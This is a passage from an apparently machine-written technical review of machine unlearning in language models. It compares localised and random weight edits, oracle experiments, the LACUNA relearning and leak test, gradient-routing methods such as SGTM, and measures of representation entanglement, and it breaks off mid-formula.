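On TOFU, Jia and colleagues found that updating random subsets of weights did slightly worse than global updates. It should have done better if editing fewer weights were enough to explain the gains. Lee and colleagues ran no global update, but their results for random selection also favor a larger edit. Editing 80% of single weights gave an AUES of 0.536 and an MU95 of −11.40, both better than editing 10% of the value vectors. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two selections differ in the type of parameter as well as the share edited. Together, these results give little support to the intuition that a smaller edit is automatically safer.

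MemFlex, CLUE and SIMU could still owe their advantages over fuller updates simply to changing fewer parameters, because none of them was compared with a random choice of parameters. Learning rates could also explain the advantages of MemFlex and CLUE. MemFlex's baselines used a much lower learning rate than MemFlex did, and CLUE's global update probably used one that was too high. Tuning the global updates properly would take little compute and would show how much of the advantage remains.

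There is little evidence that any of these methods found the right weights. Only WAGLE beat a random control, on TOFU, and that advantage disappeared when Lee and colleagues compared whole curves on a newer model. WAGLE's WMDP result is harder to dismiss. With the same training loss, it scored 11 to 13 points higher on MMLU than the global update, and forgetting was slightly better. The hazardous knowledge also came from pretraining, unlike TOFU's invented biographies.

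That gain may also have a simple explanation. In a TOFU run with 80% of the weights selected, WAGLE chose relatively few from the query and key matrices, which determine how much each position attends to the others, and more from the MLPs and the matrices that carry information between positions. If it does the same on WMDP, freezing the query and key matrices might achieve much of the benefit without scoring individual weights. Comparing WAGLE with two random masks would help test this, one drawn from the whole model and one with WAGLE's share of each type of matrix. If WAGLE beat the first but not the second, its advantage would come from the types of matrix it selects rather than the individual weights.

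## Does it help to know exactly where the knowledge is stored?

If editing the weights that WAGLE or MemFlex picks works no better than editing random ones, the selector may have picked the wrong weights, or picking the right ones may not help. Experiments on ordinary language models can't show which explanation is correct, because nobody knows where those models store their knowledge. Pretraining adjusts nearly all the weights at every step, many documents may mention the same fact, and the finished model contains no record of which document changed which weight.

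Researchers usually check a proposed location indirectly, and the common checks can be circular. Two locating methods may agree only because they share a mistake. If both rely on gradients, for instance, both may miss a neuron whose effect appears only after a large change. A successful edit can also be weak evidence for a location, a problem Wang and Veitch examine. This problem is worse for unlearning, because a researcher who validates a locating method by showing that unlearning works at the location it picks can't then cite the method to explain why the unlearning worked.

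To know exactly where knowledge is stored, experimenters can first put it in a part of the model they choose. They can then test unlearning with the true location known, a condition called oracle localisation.

### Planting knowledge in chosen weights

The usual tool is the mask from restricted unlearning, applied while the model is learning. Suppose that example $x$ belongs to group $g$, and that the mask $m_g$ has ones for the weights where that group's knowledge should go. A training step is then

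$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m_g \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)\big).$$

The model uses all of its weights to make predictions, but examples from group $g$ can change only the weights in their own mask.

To plant each sentence in their INJ benchmark, Chang and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on it until the loss fell below 0.05. They froze everything outside the chosen value vectors, so resetting those vectors would return the model to exactly its earlier state. The sentence is "stored" in the vectors only in the narrow sense that they hold what is new. To recite it, the model still needs the frozen weights to recognise the start of the sentence and turn the result into words.

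Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed a more general version for training a model on several kinds of data at once. Their masks act on activations. If $a$ is the output of a layer, they replace it with

$$m\odot a + (1-m)\odot \text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The two terms add up to $a$, so the predictions don't change, but the learning signal passes only where $m=1$.

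When experimenters choose where a model stores certain knowledge, that region may also hold knowledge they did not assign to it. Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer model and, whenever the next word was "California", let the middle layers learn from it only through the first entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed anywhere. They call this absorption. It is useful when some of the data has no labels, because unlabelled examples of the same kind tend to end up in the same region.

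Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, mask the gradients of the weights directly, which disturbs the rest of training less and lets less of the target data affect other weights. They also keep other knowledge out of the reserved region, and they switch that region off on examples the model should keep, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. After training, they delete the region. Editing a finished model can't separate knowledge this cleanly, because the weights chosen for editing already serve other functions.

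### Unlearning in the right place and in the wrong one

Lee and colleagues used planted knowledge to test whether location matters for unlearning. They first fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the 90% of TOFU's invented authors that it should keep. This model had never seen the other authors (the forget set), so it represented the ideal result of unlearning. They then trained only a random 10% of its value vectors on the forget set. From this starting point, they ran unlearning twice, once on the vectors that had learned the forget set (the oracle condition) and once on another random 10% chosen from the remaining vectors (the random condition).

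They tried four losses: NPO, RMU, weighted gradient ascent and DPO. Weighted gradient ascent gives less weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability, and DPO trains the model to prefer a version of "I don't know" to the original answer. They used the same two metrics as in their test of WAGLE and MemFlex. AUES covers the whole retain-forget trade-off, and MU95 measures forgetting once utility has fallen to 95%. Higher is better for both.

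| Model and loss | AUES, random | AUES, oracle | MU95, random | MU95, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, weighted ascent | 0.586 ± 0.020 | 0.593 ± 0.016 | −10.33 ± 1.73 | −10.00 ± 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NPO | 0.625 ± 0.016 | 0.619 ± 0.011 | −9.45 ± 1.91 | −8.56 ± 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 0.497 ± 0.013 | 0.492 ± 0.012 | −13.26 ± 1.06 | −13.60 ± 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 0.506 ± 0.030 | 0.502 ± 0.017 | −13.75 ± 0.91 | −13.64 ± 0.63 |
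| OLMo 2 7B, weighted ascent | 0.609 ± 0.020 | 0.605 ± 0.011 | −13.88 ± 0.58 | −13.77 ± 0.45 |
| OLMo 2 7B, NPO | 0.638 ± 0.015 | 0.639 ± 0.017 | −14.19 ± 0.47 | −14.33 ± 0.58 |
| OLMo 2 7B, DPO | 0.561 ± 0.011 | 0.568 ± 0.013 | −13.62 ± 0.31 | −13.52 ± 0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B, RMU | 0.437 ± 0.024 | 0.439 ± 0.020 | −12.95 ± 0.69 | −13.62 ± 1.32 |

The oracle did better than the random vectors in 9 of the 16 comparisons and worse in 7, which is about what we would expect if location made no difference. All the p-values were above 0.3.

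Those p-values are weaker evidence than they look. For AUES, Lee and colleagues repeatedly swapped matching points between the two curves and counted how often the gap became at least as large as the real one. But all the points on a curve are blends of the same two models, so they aren't independent measurements. The spread across the five random seeds is a better measure of the uncertainty. If the runs are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for NPO on Llama rules out an oracle advantage of more than about 0.015 in AUES, but is consistent with an advantage of about 3 points in MU95. The experiment is good evidence that knowing the location doesn't greatly improve the overall trade-off, but weaker evidence that it doesn't improve it at all.

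The oracle had no significant advantage with personal data either. Lee and colleagues repeated the NPO experiment on 2,025 synthetic records containing details such as phone numbers and email addresses. The AUES was 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for the random vectors (p = 0.44).

### How the wrong vectors can do the job

An MLP layer adds up the contributions of its value vectors, so a change to one vector can cancel a change to another. Suppose learning a fact added $\delta$ to the value vector $v_1$. If the forgotten question activates the first neuron with strength 2, the layer's output has changed by $2\delta$. The oracle edit subtracts $\delta$ from $v_1$, which undoes the change for every input. A random edit might change $v_2$ instead. If the same question activates the second neuron with strength 1, subtracting $2\delta$ from $v_2$ also restores the output for that question.

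However, the cancellation depends on the input. If a reworded question activates the two neurons with strengths 2 and 0.5, the layer's output still contains $2\delta - \delta = \delta$, half of the planted change. When text activates only the second neuron, the edit adds an unwanted $-2\delta$. We might therefore expect random edits to do more damage and generalise worse.

A real model has far more vectors than this example. In Llama 3.1 8B, 10% of the value vectors is about 46,000 vectors with 4,096 entries each, and they only have to counteract what the model learned from 400 question-answer pairs. With that many vectors, training can probably find combinations that cancel the planted answers and hardly affect anything else.

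The oracle runs also gained surprisingly little from having the right weights. Setting the chosen vectors back to their earlier values would recreate the ideal model exactly, but none of the four losses produced that solution. The best average MU95 was −8.56, far from the ideal of zero. Most of these losses only push the model away from its old answers, without specifying what it would have computed if it had never learned them. The oracle result might therefore reflect weak losses as much as an unimportant location.

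Lee and colleagues tested this explanation in a follow-up on Llama. Instead of using an ordinary unlearning loss, they minimised the squared distance between each layer's MLP output and the ideal model's, which gives the edited vectors a much more precise target. The three random sets they tried reproduced the ideal model's MLP outputs about as well as the one oracle set did. This makes it less likely that the oracle and random sets performed equally well only because the earlier losses were imprecise. The method can't be used for real unlearning because it requires a copy of the model that unlearning is supposed to produce.

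Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of parameters. This is well supported if "effective" refers to the model's outputs. But in the random condition, the vectors that learned the forget set stayed frozen during unlearning, so they still contain everything they learned, and the rest of the model has changed to counteract it. This may be good enough for a company that only lets users ask questions. It's more worrying if the company publishes the weights, because further training might undo those changes and bring the answers back. Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning test to check this.

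### LACUNA: planted personal data and a test for leaks

LACUNA, a testbed released in July 2026, adds that test. Its developers continued pretraining two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on personal details of invented people mixed with neutral text. They split the people into groups and assigned each group a mask, which is a set of individual weights scattered at random through the model. Each mask covers 5% of the weights, and no two masks overlap. Masks made of whole neurons and attention heads worked about as well for memorisation, but the developers preferred individual weights because these require no assumptions about the architecture. With masks of 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model memorised enough to be useful.

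The details to forget were email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities or driver's licence numbers. In each run, the retain set used a different kind of detail from the forget set, because some unlearning methods did badly when the two sets used the same kind.

LACUNA's main new measure is localisation precision, which shows whether unlearning changed the planted weights more than the others. First, each weight gets a score $s$ for how much unlearning changed it. If we pick one weight at random from inside the mask and another from outside, precision is the probability that the inside weight has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

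$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{in}} > s_{\text{out}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{in}} = s_{\text{out}}).$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots true positives against false positives. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and one that changes every planted weight more than any other weight gets 1. The simplest way to score a weight is by how much unlearning changed it. Other scores measure how far unlearning reversed the change made during planting, or compare the change from unlearning with the change the same method makes to a model that has nothing planted in those weights. The developers tried every applicable score and reported the highest AUC for each method, so the low results below are not due to a poor choice of score.

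The comparison covered four methods. SimNPO can update the whole model. MemFlex edits the modules where the forget and retain gradients diverge. AlphaEdit changes the matrices of value vectors in layers 4 to 8, and tries to protect other knowledge by restricting the direction of the change. If $W$ is one of these matrices, the new one is $W + \Delta P$, where $P$ is a projection that maps the activations $k$ of protected facts to zero, so that $(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$. The fourth method, OracleGrad, is given the forget mask and uses plain gradient difference to edit only the weights in it.

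These are the results for forgetting email addresses. The memorisation columns give the percentage of answer tokens the model still predicts correctly, which should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set.

| Method | Precision, 1B | Forget set, 1B | Retain set, 1B | Forget set, 7B | Retain set, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
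| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | 9.8% | 100.0% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.5 |

AlphaEdit did worst. In the 1B model, it did slightly more damage to the details it should have kept than to those it should have removed. The developers found that both kinds of question produced overlapping activations because they had the same format, so stronger edits lowered both scores almost equally. When the activations for the forget set lie mostly in directions that the projection protects, AlphaEdit can't change much.

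SimNPO was effective at making the model forget, but its changes were almost indiscriminate, and the 7B model's MMLU score fell by nearly 29 points. The drop was between 25 and 31 points for all four kinds of detail. This may be partly due to the settings, since SimNPO used the same learning rate in both models, whereas OracleGrad used half the rate in the larger one.

In the 7B model, MemFlex matched OracleGrad on both memorisation measures and on MMLU, even though its localisation precision was no better than chance. However, the appendix reports damage that these measures don't capture. The probability that the model assigned to the complete retained answers was close to zero after MemFlex, compared with 99.9% after OracleGrad. After MemFlex, the model still ranked each correct token first, but with much less confidence.

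OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses did not extend to phone numbers. In the 1B model, OracleGrad left 6.3% of the phone number tokens correct, compared with 1.5% for MemFlex and 1.7% for SimNPO. In the 7B model, it left 11.0% correct, compared with 9.9% for MemFlex and 1.1% for SimNPO.

OracleGrad has high precision by design, because it can't change anything outside the mask. Its precision probably falls short of 1 because some weights inside the mask didn't change. If each weight is scored by how much it changed, an AUC of 0.915 means that about 83% of the weights inside the mask changed.

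The low precision of the others is harder to interpret, because every layer and module contains roughly the same share of planted weights. Choosing certain layers or modules therefore can't raise precision much above 0.5. LACUNA also measured precision within only the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex can edit, and it was no better there, so these methods don't single out the planted weights within a module. But LACUNA can't show whether they would find knowledge concentrated in a few layers or modules, as they were designed to do.

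### What leaked after further training

For their relearning test, the developers fine-tuned each unlearned model on other people's personal details, which the model had already memorised and which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then counted how many of 100 forgotten people's details the model revealed at least once in 200 prompting attempts. Because the fine-tuning data never mentioned the forgotten details, any leak beyond lucky guesses must come from knowledge that survived unlearning.

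Models edited with AlphaEdit or MemFlex to forget email addresses still leaked large parts of the forget set. Those edited with SimNPO leaked less, and those edited with OracleGrad leaked least, including the 7B model, where MemFlex and OracleGrad had looked equally good on memorisation. The developers take this as a sign that precise edits erase knowledge that other edits only hide.

The numerical fields fit this explanation less well. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, despite a precision of only about 0.51. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model. The 7B models generally leaked much less than the 1B models, and the developers can't say whether larger models forget more thoroughly or their attack was too weak at that size.

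The link between precision and leakage also rests mainly on one method, OracleGrad, which is the only precise one of the four. The other three have a precision between 0.500 and 0.522 in every setting, and differences that small can hardly explain why SimNPO leaks less than MemFlex. SimNPO's resistance in the 7B model might partly reflect the general damage it did. OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in several ways besides its precision.

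### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lee and colleagues found that knowing the right location hardly helped, while the LACUNA paper reports that it helped a lot. But the two studies compared different things. Lee and colleagues used the same loss on the right vectors and on an equal number of wrong ones. The LACUNA paper compares editing the right weights under one loss with other methods that used different losses, numbers of editable weights and training schedules. Its appendix gives full results for the same four methods, but doesn't include gradient difference on a random 5% of the weights or without restriction.

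A random mask might also have done well in the leak test. That test fine-tuned the models in the same way they were first taught to answer questions about people, by training small matrices added to the last two layers. This could easily repair an edit that had mostly disrupted how those layers give answers. OracleGrad can change only 5% of the weights in those layers, so most of its effect must come from changes elsewhere. The same would be true of a random 5% mask. Guo and colleagues' relearning test on athletes is a reason for caution, because random edits and global updates resisted relearning about as well as edits to the supposed storage place.

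The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest when similar outcomes are compared. Lee and colleagues measured memorisation by extraction strength, which LACUNA also reports. On email addresses in the 1B model, extraction strength on the forget set was 15.9% for both MemFlex and OracleGrad. In the 7B model, it was 13.1% for all four methods, apparently the lowest value possible for these answers. From these figures alone, location would seem to have made little difference to forgetting. OracleGrad's clearest advantage on email addresses appeared after further training, which Lee and colleagues didn't try.

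LACUNA's planting procedure favours its oracle more than Lee and colleagues' does. LACUNA uses a separate mask for the retained details, so an edit to the forget mask can't change the weights trained on them. Lee and colleagues trained every weight on the retained authors, then trained 10% of the value vectors on the forget set. Their oracle edit therefore had to change vectors that also held knowledge worth keeping. Their setup is probably closer to an ordinary model, in which nothing separates private details from other knowledge.

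The units differ too. Lee and colleagues planted knowledge in whole value vectors, while LACUNA's masks scatter it over single weights of many kinds, including attention weights. This difference may not matter much, because one weight can compensate for another that feeds the same output, just as one value vector can compensate for another. But nobody seems to have tested whether compensation is harder when the knowledge is also spread over attention layers.

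### What clean removal looks like

Shilov and colleagues provide a useful standard for relearning tests. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. After deleting the reserved weights, they trained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles and measured how long it took to predict biology text as well as a model that had never had biology removed.

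| How they removed biology | Training steps to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU after normal training | 50 |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 |

The two models trained without biology articles show how long learning biology takes when there is little to recover. Relearning took about as long after the reserved weights were deleted, but was much faster after RMU. Knowing where the knowledge is stored can therefore make very thorough removal possible, if training has also taught the rest of the model to work without the weights that hold it.

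This doesn't settle the dispute about unlearning, because Shilov and colleagues compared deleting a prepared region with using a quite different method on a normally trained model. Their approach also requires developers to decide before pretraining what might need to be removed, so it can't help with a request to delete something the model has already learned through normal training. They estimate that it makes training on general knowledge 5% to 6% less efficient. Still, the LACUNA developers also suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights from the start, because normal training may not store memories in any compact place.

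### The comparison that would decide it

The missing experiment would run gradient difference on a LACUNA model under three conditions, editing only the weights that hold the forget set, only a random set of the same size from outside both planted masks, or the whole model. It would use several random sets, tune the learning rate separately for each condition, and compare runs that forget and retain equally well before the attack. It would then apply the leak test to all of them and to a model that never saw the forgotten details. Testing that last model would show how many of the details an attacker would get by guessing.

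If the oracle edits leak less than the random ones, the location matters for lasting removal even when it makes no difference to ordinary answers. Lee and colleagues' result would still hold, but only for a model's behavior before further training. If the random edits leak just as little, OracleGrad's success in LACUNA probably came from its loss or from editing few weights. The global update would help separate these explanations. If it also leaks little, the loss is probably responsible. If only the two small sets of edits leak little, the benefit comes from editing few weights.

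Running the leak test on Lee and colleagues' models would show whether the answer depends on how the knowledge got into the weights. Planting knowledge in a few neighbouring layers would also be useful, because both studies scattered it through the whole network. Lee and colleagues say it's unclear whether their findings apply to models that learned with all their weights. Even if the oracle clearly won, that would show only that the right location is worth finding when there is one. After ordinary training, the target knowledge may share its weights with much of what the model should keep.

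## How is overlap with other knowledge measured, and does it cause damage?

Researchers call this overlap entanglement, and many expect it to determine how much unlearning damages the knowledge a model should keep. But they use the word for at least three things, and measuring one may provide little information about the others.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget virology but keep the rest of medicine. The model may produce similar internal vectors for texts about viruses and texts about vaccines, which is called entanglement of representations. Later layers then receive nearly the same input in both cases, so an edit that disrupts how the model handles texts about viruses will probably also disrupt how it handles texts about vaccines.

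The two topics may also depend on the same weights. Write $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the prediction loss on the forget set and the retain set. A gradient ascent step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta g_f$, which changes the retain loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} \approx \eta\, g_f\cdot g_r.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step makes the model worse at both topics. If they are perpendicular, a small step does almost no harm to the retain set, even when both topics use the same weights. MemFlex applies this idea by not editing modules whose two gradients are nearly parallel.

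Finally, facts can be linked in the world or in the training text, regardless of what a particular model has learned. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon. Removing one capability may then do some harm to the other, whichever weights are edited.

Two topics can be entangled in one of these ways but not another. For example, a model might keep them well separated in its last layer and still use the same early weights to process the grammar of both.

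### Measuring the overlap of representations

To measure the overlap, researchers run examples from both sets through the model and record one vector for each example. This gives two clouds of points. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed comparing the spread within the clouds with the distance between their centres. If $\phi_i$ is the vector for example $i$, $R$ and $S$ are the retain and forget sets, $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are their mean vectors, and $\mu$ is the mean of all the examples together, the score is

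$$\text{VES} = \frac{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lVert\phi_i-\mu_R\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}\lVert\phi_j-\mu_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{2}\left(\lVert\mu_R-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_S-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

Later work calls this the variance entanglement score. A higher score means more entanglement.

In a small example, the vectors lie on a number line, with two retain texts at 0 and 2 and two forget texts at 4 and 6. Every text is 1 away from the centre of its own group, so the top of the fraction is $1+1=2$. The centres are at 1 and 5 and the overall mean is 3, so the bottom is $\frac{1}{2}(2^2+2^2)=4$ and the score is 0.5. If the forget texts move to 8 and 10, the spread stays the same but the centres are twice as far apart. The bottom then rises to 16, and the score falls to a quarter of its earlier value, 0.125.

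Because the score uses only centres and spreads, it can be high even when the two groups are clearly separate. If the retain texts are at −1 and 1 and the forget texts at −10 and 10, both groups have their centre at 0, so the score is infinite even though no forget text is near a retain text. The relative size of the groups also matters, because the overall mean lies closer to the larger group. If the centres and spreads stay the same, the score is up to twice as high when the groups are equal in size as when one is tiny.

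Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids the problem with centres by comparing the texts in pairs. It uses a similarity function such as $k(x,y)=\exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to 1 for neighbouring vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r,r')} + \overline{k(s,s')} - 2\,\overline{k(r,s)},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs of retain texts, pairs of forget texts, and mixed pairs. Identical clouds give zero. Someone has to choose the width $\sigma$, and once the clouds are several widths apart, moving them further apart barely changes the result.

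The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into another. When the points lie on a line, this is easy to calculate by sorting both clouds, pairing their points in order, and averaging the squared distances between pairs. The distance is hard to estimate reliably for vectors with a thousand entries, so the sliced version projects both clouds onto many random lines and averages the results from each line.

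| Retain texts | Forget texts | Variance entanglement score | MMD² with σ = 2 | Squared Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 4, 6 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 16 |
| 0, 2 | 8, 10 | 0.125 | 1.60 | 64 |
| −1, 1 | −10, 10 | infinite | 1.30 | 81 |

Less entanglement means a lower variance score but a higher MMD or Wasserstein distance. All three measure only representations, so they would not detect overlap between two topics that share weights but produce different vectors.

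### Links between facts, and what leaks

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, measured links between facts. They built a network of people, places and things from the seven Harry Potter books, connecting those that appear in the same chapters, and another from Wikipedia articles about United States senators. They then scored each prompt $x$ by the names in it:

$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{n\,\in\,x} \text{freq}(n)\times 0.85^{\,\text{hops}(n)}.$$

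Here $\text{freq}(n)$ is how often the prompt mentions $n$, and $\text{hops}(n)$ is the number of links from $n$ to the nearest of a few central entities, such as the main characters. A prompt that mentions Harry and a minor character one link from him, once each, would score $1+0.85=1.85$. Adding a connected name always raises the score.

The tests covered four models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. Before unlearning, higher-scoring prompts got more factual answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. The correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33 after WHP, which trains the model to continue forget-set text in a generic way and is named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter?*. After GA+KL, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output on the retain set, the correlations were negative for every model in both domains, at −0.14 to −0.25.

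They explain the change of sign by saying that a well-connected fact shares parameters with many other facts in the forget set. Gradient ascent on each of those facts damages the shared parameters again, so the best-connected facts are damaged most. That is plausible, but they measured no parameters or gradients. Gradient ascent may instead have taught the models to do badly whenever several names from the forget set appear together.

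They tested whether the link is causal by rewriting prompts to add or remove names and scoring how factual the answers were from 0 to 1.

| Change to the prompts | After WHP | After GA+KL |
|---|---|---|
| Names added to low-scoring prompts | 0.11 → 0.69 | 0.13 → 0.04 |
| Names removed from high-scoring prompts | 0.74 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.62 |

Every change goes in the direction that the correlations predict, but the rewrites alter more than the score. In one example, a sentence about Hermione casting a spell in a battle gains the name of the spell, two friends, a house and the battle itself, which gives the model far more information. In another, a sentence naming four characters and the villain becomes "Several students gathered in a hidden room before the final battle", which no longer identifies the story. Shah and colleagues' automated judges are asked how much of a response is objectively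 verifiable, but the printed instruction includes neither the question nor the right answer, so a true statement about something else could count as recall.

The starting values are also hard to reconcile with a negative correlation, which would put the low-scoring prompts higher. After GA+KL, the high-scoring prompts started at 0.37 and the low-scoring ones at 0.13. Rephrasing questions as appeals to authority gave the highest average scores of any style, yet it raised recall after GA+KL by 5 to 17 percentage points in all eight combinations of model and domain. The study is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism, although the change of sign suggests that the best-connected facts are not always the hardest to remove. It also provides little evidence about damage to knowledge that the model should keep, because it measures which forgotten facts leak.

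### Evidence from changing the data

Zhao and colleagues had looked at damage more directly in 2024, using image classifiers. They trained a network, recorded its vector for every training image, and ranked the images by their distance from the overall mean. The 3,000 most distant images became a forget set with low entanglement, and images further down the ranking formed the medium and high sets. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the three sets had entanglement scores of 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Even a score of 310 indicates a lot of overlap, because the centres of the forget set and the remaining images were only about an eighth as far apart as a typical image was from the centre of its own group.

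The researchers compared each unlearned network with one retrained without the forget set. For the forget, retain and test images separately, they took one minus the difference in accuracy between the two networks, then multiplied the three results. Differences of 10 percentage points on all three would give a score of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. Every unlearning method scored worse when the forget and retain sets were highly entangled than when they were less entangled. Methods that teach the network false labels for the forget images did especially badly, probably because a false label for one image also affects the network's predictions for neighbouring images in the retain set.

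But the more entangled forget sets also contained images that the network had memorised more strongly. The average memorisation score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.08 to 0.13 to 0.39 as entanglement increased. Zhao and colleagues found separately that strongly memorised images are harder to unlearn, so memorisation could explain some of the effect. When they built forget sets by memorisation instead, the least memorised set was the easiest for most methods, although its entanglement score was 21,134, about 13 times that of the "high" set in the other experiment. Entanglement alone clearly doesn't determine the difficulty. Their check with MMD is also weaker than it sounds, because on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the variance score quadrupled from the low to the high set while MMD changed by less than 0.1%.

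The text that first taught a language model a fact seems to affect unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three models on 862 invented facts about 100 people and then tried to remove 100 of the facts. As unlearning went on, they plotted the knowledge they wanted to keep against the knowledge they wanted to remove, each as a share of its starting level, and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the model lost both at the same rate.

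When the models had learned from short biographies that mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, the area was between 0.45 and 0.61, so unlearning was barely selective. Removing everything about 12 chosen people instead raised the area in all 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.13. With the original 100 facts, writing each biography as a series of one-fact sentences raised it by 0.09 to 0.14.

Removing everything about a person may also be easier because none of the facts to keep are about that person. The separate sentences make a better test because the facts to forget and the facts to keep stay the same. But these sentences also look more like the ones Wu and colleagues used for unlearning and testing, which could explain part of the gain. Nobody measured the overlap inside these models, so we can only infer that mixed text produced entangled representations.

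### Fixing the storage place during training

A cleaner test would keep the data and the unlearning method the same and change only the model. That requires some control over entanglement, which gradient routing can provide by confining what a model learns from certain examples to chosen weights. The version that Shilov and colleagues used to reserve weights for biology is called selective gradient masking, or SGTM, and it treats training examples in three ways:

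| Training example | What changes during training | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The gradients of all other weights become zero | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | The reserved weights are zero while the model makes its prediction | Other weights only |
| Unlabelled | Nothing | All weights |

In their Wikipedia experiment, 90% of the articles that a classifier had not marked as biology went into the unlabelled group, and many of those probably contained some biology. Absorption, the effect that Cloud and colleagues saw with "California", helps with these articles. Once the reserved weights are good at predicting biology, they also contribute much of the prediction on unlabelled biology, so there is less training pressure on the rest of the model to learn it.

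Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens that could have changed any of its weights. After they deleted the reserved weights, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

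Shilov and colleagues also compared the size of the gradients in each part of the model, relative to the size of its weights. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than English text did. In the rest of the model, the two languages produced relative gradients of similar size, even though deleting the reserved weights removed most of the model's Spanish. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. Two large gradients need not interfere with each other, because their product $g_f\cdot g_r$ is close to zero when they are nearly perpendicular.

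On Wikipedia, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than both models trained without biology articles, as intended, when compared at the same level of general performance. One of those two models was also trained without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. On these subjects, the SGTM model's performance fell between theirs, so it had learned something from the articles while picking up less of their biology. These results are based on prediction loss because the models were small and not capable enough to give meaningful scores on WMDP.

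Reserving neurons for one topic doesn't guarantee that deleting them will spare other knowledge. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model so that 20 words related to virology updated only 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The damage was greater on biology only after they briefly trained the model on ordinary text to repair it. They then trained it on two biology papers to see whether the knowledge would come back, and the remaining increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on ordinary text.

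Later work applied the approach to larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put several categories of dangerous knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. They report that, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, one such model can approximate several models that were each trained without a different category. They describe the work as preliminary. Anthropic collaborated on it but has not used it in production models.

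### Six models that differ in entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, ran a cleaner test by using SGTM to produce models that separate biology from other topics to different degrees. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles, applying SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They then used ordinary methods to unlearn biology from each model, without deleting the reserved weights.

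They put the SGTM steps at the end of training because scattering them throughout would have let absorption separate biology strongly even in the models with few such steps.

To check the separation, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the last layer's vectors over each text and scaled the result to length one. The variance entanglement score, MMD and the sliced Wasserstein distance all showed biology moving away from the other topics as the share of SGTM steps grew. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups of three than to six evenly spaced steps. Medicine, chemistry and environmental science also drifted away from unrelated topics such as history, though three to four times less than biology did. The researchers suspect that unlabelled biology in those articles caused the drift.

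They then applied three unlearning methods, without giving them any information about how the models had been trained. Two were weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the latter editing layers 5 to 7 of the 16-layer models. Weight divergence regularisation, or WDR, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values $\theta_0$. With $N$ for the number of weights and $\lambda$ for the strength of the push, it minimises

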